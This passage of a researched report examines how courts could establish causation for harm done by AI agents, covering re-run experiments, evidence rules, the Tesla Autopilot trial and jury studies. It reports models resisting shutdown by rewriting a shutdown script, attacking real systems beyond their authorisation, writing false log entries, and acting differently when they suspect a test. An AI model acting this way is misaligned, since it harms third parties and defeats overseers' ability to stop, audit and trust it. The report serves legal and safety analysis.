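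The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which put most of the blame on the configuration error. In September, it withdrew that judgment and found that the model had been reckless and biased in how it read the evidence. The transcript had not changed, but the later diagnosis points much more towards the developer.

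Interpretability contributed only a little to the change. The researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary text, to 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the tool's text suggested that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing nearby to suggest this. A second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in such passages than in comparable ones (11.6 against 8.2 per cent of positions).

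Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the first tool's output can include invented details and the second returns only a score for a single word. Both tools also just read the activations, so even a reliable reading would show only that the model had some internal doubt. The researchers had to re-run the incident to test whether stronger doubt would have stopped the upload.

### Resisting shutdown or misreading an instruction

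A dispute from 2025 shows how re-runs can separate two explanations of the same behaviour. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. In 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the shutdown program so that it could carry on, even though it had been instructed to allow itself to be shut down.

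Many people took this as evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected instead that the models were confused, because they had been told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which came first. The researchers read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same experiment and found that it was mostly about completing the task. When they added a statement that accepting shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared in Gemini, o3 and o3's smaller relative, o4-mini.

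Palisade replied with further experiments on more models, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) and a later update. Clearer wording reduced resistance in many cases, but some models, notably o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still resisted. Resistance increased when the prompt said the model would never run again. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing orders and ought to carry the most weight. Palisade concluded that ambiguous instructions could not fully explain the resistance.

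The two sides were partly answering different questions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that the unclear priority was a but-for cause of the resistance in their runs. That does not rule out a drive for self-preservation, because a clear enough order might outweigh one. Palisade showed that some resistance survives clearer orders, but that does not establish self-preservation, because a model that training has made very persistent might ignore an order to stop so it can finish the remaining problems. The warning that the model would never run again is the best evidence for self-preservation, although it also makes the prompt read more like a story about an AI that fights for its life.

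A court would not have to decide whether the agent was confused or determined to avoid shutdown. If a developer sold an agent that disabled its off switch when instructions conflicted, the design might well be defective either way. The re-runs are more useful for judging the user's role. If the resistance disappears whenever the instructions are clear, the developer can argue that the user's wording contributed to the harm. That argument fails if the agent still resists under clear instructions.

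### The probability of necessity

Re-runs produce frequencies, which a court can compare in the same way as the error rates of a careless and a careful scheduling agent. The general formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let *p1* be the share of re-runs in which the harm recurs when everything is as it was, and *p0* the share in which it recurs after the investigator changes one factor. The probability that the factor was necessary for the harm is then

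(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose investigators re-run the woman's case, in which a man told the agent to get him an earlier scan "whatever it takes". In this example, with invented numbers, the agent cancels another patient's appointment in 6 per cent of runs with the original instruction and design, and in 1 per cent with a clearer instruction. The probability that the vague instruction was necessary for the cancellation is then (6 − 1) / 6, or 0.83, which is well above the threshold of more likely than not.

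The formula considers only the runs that end in harm and gives the share of those that the clearer instruction would have prevented. The second figure alone, that the harm fails to occur in 99 per cent of runs with a clearer instruction, does not show that the original instruction almost certainly caused the harm, because the harm also fails to occur in 94 per cent of runs when nothing has changed.

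For the formula to be exact, the re-runs must reproduce the original conditions, and the investigator must change only the factor in question. The actual incident must also have been typical of the runs that end in harm. Finally, the clearer instruction must never cause a cancellation in a run that would otherwise have been harmless. If it sometimes does, the true probability is higher than the formula's result.

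Now suppose the investigators restore the vague instruction and add an approval step to the agent, and the harm again recurs in 1 per cent of runs. The missing approval step also scores 0.83, so the man's wording and the company's design both pass the test. The scores cannot be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 1.67. Equal scores also do not justify dividing the damages in half.

This is because the two causes overlap. Of every 100 runs, six end in harm. The clearer instruction would have prevented five of the six, and so would the approval step, so in at least four of the six, either change alone would have been enough. In those runs, it took both the vague instruction and the missing approval step for the agent to cancel the scan. The experiment can establish this, but not how much each party should pay.

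Small differences also take many runs to establish. If the investigators ran each version only 100 times and saw six cancellations in one version and one in the other, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the instruction made no difference. With 1,000 runs of each version and 60 cancellations against 10, a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. That many runs is practical for a scheduling task lasting a few minutes, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

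### Which clearer instruction?

Anthropic's investigators avoided that cost by restarting each incident shortly before the harmful action, editing the text the model had received, and letting the model continue for a few steps. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into a fictional company's system but attacked a real company with almost the same name. Its reasoning described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. The table gives Anthropic's results and the probability of necessity calculated from them.

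| What the researchers added | Re-runs in which the model still accessed the real company's system | Probability that its absence was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | – |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 0.03 |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 0.67 |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 1 |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This suggests that the model had wrongly assumed it had permission, and that checking for authorisation would have been a better safeguard than checking whether the target was real. The log and the model's explanation could not have provided nearly as specific a diagnosis.

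The table also shows that the score depends on which alternative an investigator chooses. The absence of a banner scores 0.67 and the absence of a direct prohibition scores 1, so an operator who wanted less blame to fall on the exercise's wording would prefer the banner as the comparison. The experiment can't determine which of the two a reasonable operator would have provided. The court has to make that judgment about the standard of care before it can interpret the score.

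The timing of a reminder matters in the same way. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5, immediately before it acted, to stay within the limits of its task, it stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs. When they gave the same reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 per cent, and without a reminder it never stopped. If stopping would have prevented the harm, the absence of a reminder immediately before the action scores 0.9, and its absence three turns earlier scores 0.4. A claimant may therefore win by arguing that the agent should have had a check before each risky action, but lose by arguing that it should have had a warning at the start of the task.

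The experiments on Mythos 5 also bear on its claim that it believed it was in a simulation. At one point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still took the harmful step in roughly 45 per cent of re-runs, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that a live public server was on the other end stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Simple confusion would not explain this, because a confused model should have taken the harmful step less often when the evidence improved.

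### Chance and the choice of starting point

Re-runs of the same incident can differ because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave several models internet access and the same hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Across all the models, UK AISI found such actions in 10 runs. It logged 19 actions in total, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

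A developer who repeats an incident ten times and sees no harm has only weak evidence that the original was a freak event. If the true rate of harm were 6 per cent, ten harmless runs in a row would happen more than half the time.

Good behaviour can also be a matter of luck. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The researchers restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten further actions, and it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the re-runs. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

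The results also depend on where the re-run starts. The harm may recur in most runs if investigators restart the scheduling agent one step before the cancellation, when it has already chosen its plan, but in only a few if they restart it from the man's first message. They can start late to test an approval step, which would have operated just before the command, but they need to re-run the full task to test the effect of the man's wording. Anthropic acknowledges that a model in its partial re-runs may have been continuing misconduct already in the earlier text.

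### A different version of the model

A re-run provides evidence about the original incident only if the original model is still available. A company could offer its current model instead, but Anthropic's results show that this can be misleading.

In re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, Mythos 5 declined to continue about 23 per cent of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 every time. Someone who tested only Opus 5 would conclude that the incident could hardly have happened. But in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost always continued, so testing a newer model in place of the original can mislead in either direction.

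A later model that behaves better may show that a safer design was possible, but the claimant would still have to show that the developer could reasonably have built it at the time. To establish what caused the original harm, the developer needs to keep the exact version of the model, its settings and the surrounding software. The duties to keep logs do not clearly extend to the model itself.

### Models that suspect a test

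A model may notice that a re-run is a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In a re-run, a model may behave better than it would in a clinic if it thinks somebody is assessing its safety, or worse if it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and saw severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of that model's runs, against 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Whenever one of the newer models took such an action, it had correctly said that the environment was a simulation.

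UK AISI and Anthropic examined the British incident separately, UK AISI in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A claimant who relied on a newer model as proof of a safer design would therefore face the objection that the model may have behaved better because it recognised the evaluation.

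The probability of necessity is less sensitive to this problem than the raw rates are. If treating the re-run as a test halves the model's harm rate in every version, the invented figures of 6 and 1 per cent become 3 and 0.5 per cent, and the probability is still 0.83. But the probability will be wrong if the change being tested also makes the model more likely to treat the re-run as a test. Suppose a clearer instruction would on its own reduce the harm rate from 6 to 3 per cent, but its unusually careful wording also makes the model treat the re-run as a test, and the rate falls to 1 per cent. The true probability is 0.5, which does not meet the "more likely than not" standard, but the measured one is 0.83.

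Investigators can reduce the bias by using the original files and messages, simulating as little as possible and varying how they word each change. They can also check the model's reasoning or activations for signs of suspicion, and compare runs with and without those signs. A model may still have been suspicious without showing it.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Someone who blames the developer may also want to identify the training data that made the model behave as it did. This is usually much harder than testing an instruction or a safeguard. Training adjusts the same parameters in response to an enormous number of examples, so no part of the model comes from a single example. Many examples teach similar lessons, so removing one may change nothing. A behaviour can also develop from training on different tasks. A direct test would require retraining the model without the suspected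 data, which is extremely expensive for a large model, and the new model may differ in other ways by chance.

Even a developer with full access may not find a single source for a model's behaviour. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found mild forms of it in about 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, one would expect it to become more frequent, but it did not. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one, but it did not find a definitive root cause.

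Comparing whole training programmes was more informative. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, partly because staff found it much more usable and safety tests at the time showed only a small difference. In a later experiment, the company gave a broader set of such exercises to a copy of the model from midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

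Anthropic now considers it a mistake, based on imperfect information, to have left the exercises out. A claimant could use the comparison to argue that a safer alternative design existed, without having to identify the training example that led the model to PyPI. Anthropic could answer that it did not know this when it chose between the versions, and that the exercises had seemed to make the model lazier.

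## How courts turn uncertain evidence into a finding

Suppose the woman with the cancelled scan sues the developer in an American federal court. Her lawyers have a reconstruction of the agent's log, an interpretability result and a set of re-runs. The judge first decides which of these the jury may hear. If the judge excludes her only expert on causation, she usually loses without a trial. If the case reaches trial, the jury decides whether a defect or the developer's carelessness more likely than not caused her illness.

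### The Daubert test

Ordinary witnesses mostly testify about what they saw or heard, while experts may give opinions. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that judges assessing a method's reliability should consider whether it can be or has been tested, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. A few states, including New York, still use an older test based only on general acceptance. The EU has no common test and, as Sardianos and colleagues note, leaves admissibility to national procedural law.

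The error rate is the hardest factor to assess for AI evidence, because measuring it requires cases where the right answer is known. A crime laboratory can test its examiners on fingerprints of known origin, but researchers studying AI incidents have had to plant the faults themselves or rely on experts who were often unsure.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it leaves a gap when someone presents an AI system's output without one. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). In the woman's case, an employee of the scheduling company might paste the log into a chatbot and tell the jury that it identified the clinic's software as being at fault.

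The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued that existing rules already covered AI evidence, while litigators warned that judges were accepting it at face value.

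Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided to consult technology experts before proceeding. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

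In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains that the revised draft would normally require an expert to show how the AI system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Federal judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone else can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it unless an expert can show that the system has a low error rate.

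Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, and Bellin considers the existing exceptions well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad. The committee considers hearsay rules a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. If courts adopted Bellin's approach, they would have to decide whether an AI agent's written reasoning counts as its company's own statement, since the hearsay rules let a claimant use a company's statements against it.

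### Logs, interpretability and re-runs in front of a judge

A log made by ordinary software is a record of events, so it does not need to pass the Daubert test. The woman only has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is genuine, for example by showing that the logging system produces accurate results. The company can also certify the log, but a certificate does not prove that the log's contents are reliable.

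That could change if the committee adopts another draft, Rule 901(c), which it wrote to address deepfakes. If a party produced real evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item, the other side would have to show that the item was probably authentic. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the rule would cover more than audio and video, and that possible signs of fabrication include inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody. Read literally, the draft would cover false log entries written by an agent, like those METR found in the Hugging Face incident. The committee discussed deepfakes in October 2026 but has not approved the draft.

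An expert's opinion about what the log means does have to pass the test. Another examiner can check the work if the expert traces tool calls and timestamps by hand, but if the expert relies on a language model to find the decisive step, the judge will ask how often the model is wrong. Even DeFA, one of the best methods on the Who&When benchmark, identified the wrong step nearly half the time. A judge might reasonably let the expert use such a tool to find passages worth reading, but not to prove which step was decisive.

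Interpretability evidence would have more difficulty. An expert can test a feature by changing it, which helps with the first Daubert factor, testability. But the tools' success rates mostly come from tests on planted behaviours, so their error rate on natural faults is unknown. A tool that translates activations into text is also an AI system that nobody can fully explain, and the committee's draft note would make validation studies essential. General acceptance is weak too, since Anthropic's team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

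Re-runs fit the test best. Another expert can repeat them, and the uncertainty from the number of runs is easy to calculate. If the agent cancels someone's appointment in 60 of 1,000 re-runs, the true rate is probably between about 4.5 and 7.5 per cent. That range does not cover other errors, such as using a different model version or the model behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. The opposing lawyer would therefore challenge whether the expert reliably applied the method to this case, which is the last requirement of Rule 702.

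| Evidence | Testing | Error rate | Acceptance | Likely use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log read by an expert | Another examiner can check each step | Rarely measured for AI agents | Based on established digital forensics | Proof of what the agent did and in what order |
| Log read by a language model | Tested on benchmarks | High for finding the exact step | Research tool | A guide for a human expert |
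| Interpretability result | Possible by changing a feature | Unknown for natural faults | Disputed | Support for other evidence, if admitted |
| Re-run test | The method is itself a test | Sampling error known, other errors harder to measure | Growing, with few agreed standards | Proof that a factor made a difference |

The last column is a prediction, as courts have had little opportunity to rule on such evidence from AI agents.

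Defendants also must not claim too much from re-runs. Suppose the developer's expert removes four suspected causes one at a time and the outcome never changes. Sardianos and colleagues would let the expert say that this search found no cause, but not that the product is cleared. The cause could be a fifth factor or a combination of two factors.

### Trade secrets and the claimant's expert

The woman's expert can't re-run anything without the model. In American litigation, each side can demand relevant material from the other, and judges commonly protect trade secrets by limiting who may see them, often to outside lawyers and independent experts, rather than refusing access. Yet Sardianos and colleagues observe that parties routinely cannot inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them.

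The draft Rule 707 would address this indirectly, because a judge would consider, among other factors, whether the opponent had access to the AI system that produced the evidence. If the developer presented an AI system's analysis as proof that its agent was safe, but refused to let the woman's expert examine that system, the judge could count the refusal against the developer. The rule would not help her if the developer presented no AI evidence and waited for her to prove her case.

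Access can also be too expensive to use. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident spent $400,000 on computing, and few lawyers would spend that much on one patient's claim. Her expert could do it more cheaply by designing the re-runs and having the developer carry them out on its own computers. The model's weights would stay secret, but she would have to trust the developer to use the right version and report every run. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, whose fee the parties usually share.

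### When records are missing

An adverse inference is a court's assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records in federal courts. It applies when a party should have preserved a record for litigation but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the record cannot be restored or replaced. The judge may then order measures to repair the harm to the other side, such as allowing extra evidence about the loss. The judge may tell the jury to assume the record was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the record.

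This rule gives limited protection against short retention periods. The duty to preserve normally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the scheduling company's software deleted its detailed logs after 24 hours and the woman complained two months later, the company probably broke no duty. If it received her complaint on the first day and still let the software delete the logs, a judge could order a remedy, but she would have to prove intent to obtain an adverse inference. State courts have their own rules, and some require less than intent.

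A company may also have nothing to preserve because it never recorded the information. Under HANSARD, the logging design by Sardianos and colleagues, before the system starts work each deployer would publish a signed statement of what it will record. A court could then tell a record that never existed from one that disappeared. An ordinary adverse inference would fit only a record that disappeared, but if the record never existed, the statement might be evidence that the deployer was careless in choosing what to record.

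Courts can also punish a company that withholds records. In a Florida wrongful-death suit described in Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, a family accuses Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests and has asked the judge to end the case in its favour. The EU's new rules are more generous to claimants. A court presumes a defect when the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, and the claimant does not have to prove intent.

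### Benavides v. Tesla

The trial over a fatal crash in Florida raised these problems together. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), he bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

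Tesla blamed the crash on misuse by McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and kept his foot on the accelerator, overriding the system's control of the car's speed. Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family blamed it on a defect. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

The parties also fought over the car's data. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash. The claimants then hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's own computer. Tesla later found a copy on its servers, and its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. The car's computer gave the claimants a second source of evidence, which someone harmed by an agent running on a company's servers does not have.

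In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the claimants. The jury did not have to explain its percentages, and the 33 per cent is not a measurement of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

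Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the federal appeals court in July 2026. That month, 快科技 reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If the limit is based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and Tesla's total to $172 million. If it is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the jury's punitive award would already be below the limit. The jury's division of responsibility could therefore also affect the punitive damages. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such driving systems failed in committee in March but could return.

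A driver's use of the accelerator can sometimes rule out a defect. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the pedal, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Vehicle data can establish that a driver pressed the pedal, but whether a safer design should have reacted differently is a separate question. The Miami jury evidently did not think McGee's use of the accelerator settled it.

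### How people divide cause between AI, user and developer

Jurors bring their own ideas about causes to the evidence. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on those ideas, one with 50 British and American participants and four with about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

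The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the misuse version, Brown told it to make money by hacking the bank. In the next version, he only asked it to make money quickly, and it chose hacking. In the last, he mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI developed its own aim of gaining influence.

| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
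|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses the hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants distinguished sharply between a user who ordered the crime and one who did not, but hardly at all between an AI that chose bad means to the user's goal and one that had acquired a goal of its own. Yao's framework depends on the second distinction, because the user's responsibility ends when the agent drifts from the user's goal to its own, so a jury may need clear instructions to apply it.

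The third experiment reversed the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the bank, participants rated the person 92 and the AI 25 as a cause. When the AI ordered the hack and the person carried it out, participants still rated the person higher, 83 to 57. People seem to treat an AI that follows orders partly as a tool, but expect a human to refuse.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In the misuse version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer's causal role about as high as the user's in the misuse version and about as high as the AI's in the other. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but barely changed those for the AI. The developer's ratings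 for cause and blame differed little between the two versions, which suggests that juries would show a developer little extra sympathy for not having tested.

The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, the tool scored 78 for cause and the model 69. The user scored 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although he had done the same thing in both cases. A lawyer for the man with the scheduling agent would therefore have reason to present the agent as two companies' products. The higher score for the component that acted last also resembles the error language models make when they read logs and blame a step that came after the real mistake.

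These experiments are an imperfect guide to verdicts. Participants knew what had happened, but a jury has to work that out from disputed evidence. They read variations of one story, without discussing it or receiving legal instructions. Their ratings also did not have to add up to 100. A jury that divides responsibility must do so among people and companies, and nobody has tested where it would put the 80 points that participants gave the AI. A formula may not predict this either, because Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

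### Illustration 1: the same evidence, opposite verdicts

A jury's starting beliefs can change the verdict even if everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose an expert examines an incident and reports signs of a defect. In this invented example, the same signs appear in 70 per cent of cases caused by a defect, 30 per cent of misuse cases and 40 per cent of autonomous-choice cases. To keep the calculation simple, assume that only one of the three can be the cause.

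Bayes' rule gives the probability of a defect after the report:

P(defect | signs) = P(signs | defect) × P(defect) / P(signs)

Jury A starts by thinking that defects cause 50 per cent of such incidents, misuse 30 per cent and autonomous choice 20 per cent. The signs would then appear in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 52 per cent of all incidents. Defects would account for 35 of those 52 percentage points, so the probability of a defect, given the signs, is 35/52, or 67 per cent. Jury B starts with 20 per cent for defects, 60 per cent for misuse and 20 per cent for autonomous choice.

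| Cause | Jury A before | Jury A after | Jury B before | Jury B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 50% | 67% | 20% | 35% |
| Misuse | 30% | 17% | 60% | 45% |
| Autonomous choice | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

Both juries believed the expert, but the claimant proves a defect only to Jury A. Jury B does not find misuse more likely than not either, so a claimant who had to prove one of these causes to Jury B could not recover from anyone. With this evidence, a jury finds a defect only if it initially put the probability of a defect above about one third.

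Passing the Daubert test does not solve this problem. A judge may admit the expert's method because its error rates are known (30 and 40 per cent in the example), but the jury cannot learn from those rates how common defects are to begin with. For AI incidents, nobody has measured either the error rates in realistic cases or how often each cause occurs. Public lists of incidents would be a poor substitute, because companies and victims report some kinds of failure more readily than others.

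More evidence can make the starting point matter less. If a second expert also found signs of a defect, with the same rates as the first, and the two findings were independent, Jury B's probability of a defect would rise from 35 to 53 per cent, just enough for the claimant to prove a defect. But findings about one agent are seldom independent. A log, a summary of the agent's reasoning and a language model's analysis of both may all repeat the same false entry, so the three together could be little stronger as evidence than one alone.

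### Illustration 2: the fix that nobody makes

Errors in attribution also affect what developers do before anyone is hurt. Suppose a fix costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, a net gain to society of $6 million. A developer that expects to pay for all of the harm will install the fix. If it expects to pay for only 35 per cent, because claimants often cannot prove the cause, the fix would save it $3.5 million, which is less than the fix costs, so it will not install it. It will do so only if it expects to pay for more than 40 per cent of the harm.

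Courts can also weaken the incentive by imposing liability by mistake. Suppose the agent causes $20 million of harm without the fix and $10 million with it, and reasonable care requires only the fix. Under a negligence rule, a developer that installs it should owe nothing for the remaining harm.

| How courts treat the developer | Cost without the fix | Cost with the fix | Does it install the fix? |
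|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for 35% of harm if careless, nothing if careful | $7m | $4m | Yes |
| Pays for 35% of harm whether careless or careful | $7m | $4m + $3.5m = $7.5m | No |

In the second row, courts cannot tell the careful developer from the careless one, so being careful gives a developer too little protection. If a developer were wrongly held liable whether or not it made the fix, for example for harm that another company's agent had caused, the liability would not affect its decision about the fix. But it would make the whole product less profitable and could keep a useful agent off the market. The attorneys general in the Tesla case are worried about this kind of effect.

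Higher damages can compensate for claims that fail. If a developer pays for only 35 per cent of the harm it is responsible for, multiplying each award by about 2.9 restores the full incentive. Economists use this argument to defend punitive damages. But the multiplier also increases every mistaken award, so it works best when courts miss many guilty developers and rarely blame innocent ones.

### All-or-nothing or proportionate liability

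Under the usual rule, a claimant who proves causation on the balance of probabilities recovers in full, and one who falls short receives nothing. Under proportionate liability, compensation matches the probability that the defect caused the harm, so a 35 per cent chance would lead to 35 per cent of the damages. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the jury found that both McGee and Tesla had contributed, and the percentages described their shares of responsibility rather than doubts about what had happened.

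The following table shows how both rules apply to the $4 million fix if the harm is $10 million and the evidence supports the same probability of a defect in every case.

| Probability of a defect | Developer pays, all-or-nothing | Fix made? | Developer pays, proportionate | Fix made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $0 | No | $3.5m | No |
| 45% | $0 | No | $4.5m | Yes |
| 67% | $10m | Yes | $6.7m | Yes |

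Proportionate liability is most useful in the middle row, where the usual rule would let a developer repeat the same failure for years because every claimant falls just short of proof. It does not solve the problem in the first row. If the fix really would have prevented the whole $10 million loss, the evidence understates the developer's role, and liability based on that evidence will be too low.

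If the probabilities are accurate, proportionate liability gets the total right but gets more individual payments wrong than the usual rule does. Suppose 100 people each lost $100,000, with a 35 per cent chance in each case that a defect was responsible. The developer caused $3.5 million of harm and would pay that amount, but it would be split equally, with $35,000 going to each person. The 35 people harmed by the defect would each be underpaid by $65,000, and about $2.3 million would go to the 65 people the developer had not harmed. Under the usual rule, the developer would pay nothing, and the 35 victims would go without the full $3.5 million.

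American courts allow compensation based on probability in only a few situations. One is loss of chance, and another comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case about a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not prove which one had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed each manufacturer to be held liable in proportion to its market share. A similar rule might suit a case where several companies ran interchangeable agents and nobody could tell whose had acted. It fits the cancelled scan less well, because the woman knows whose agent it was and the dispute is over why it acted.

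Proportionate liability would also attract more claims, since even weak ones would be worth something, and it would require juries to quantify their doubts. But it would make their starting beliefs less decisive. On a $10 million claim under the usual rule, one jury in the first illustration would award the full $10 million and the other would award nothing. Under proportionate liability, they would award $6.7 million and $3.5 million.
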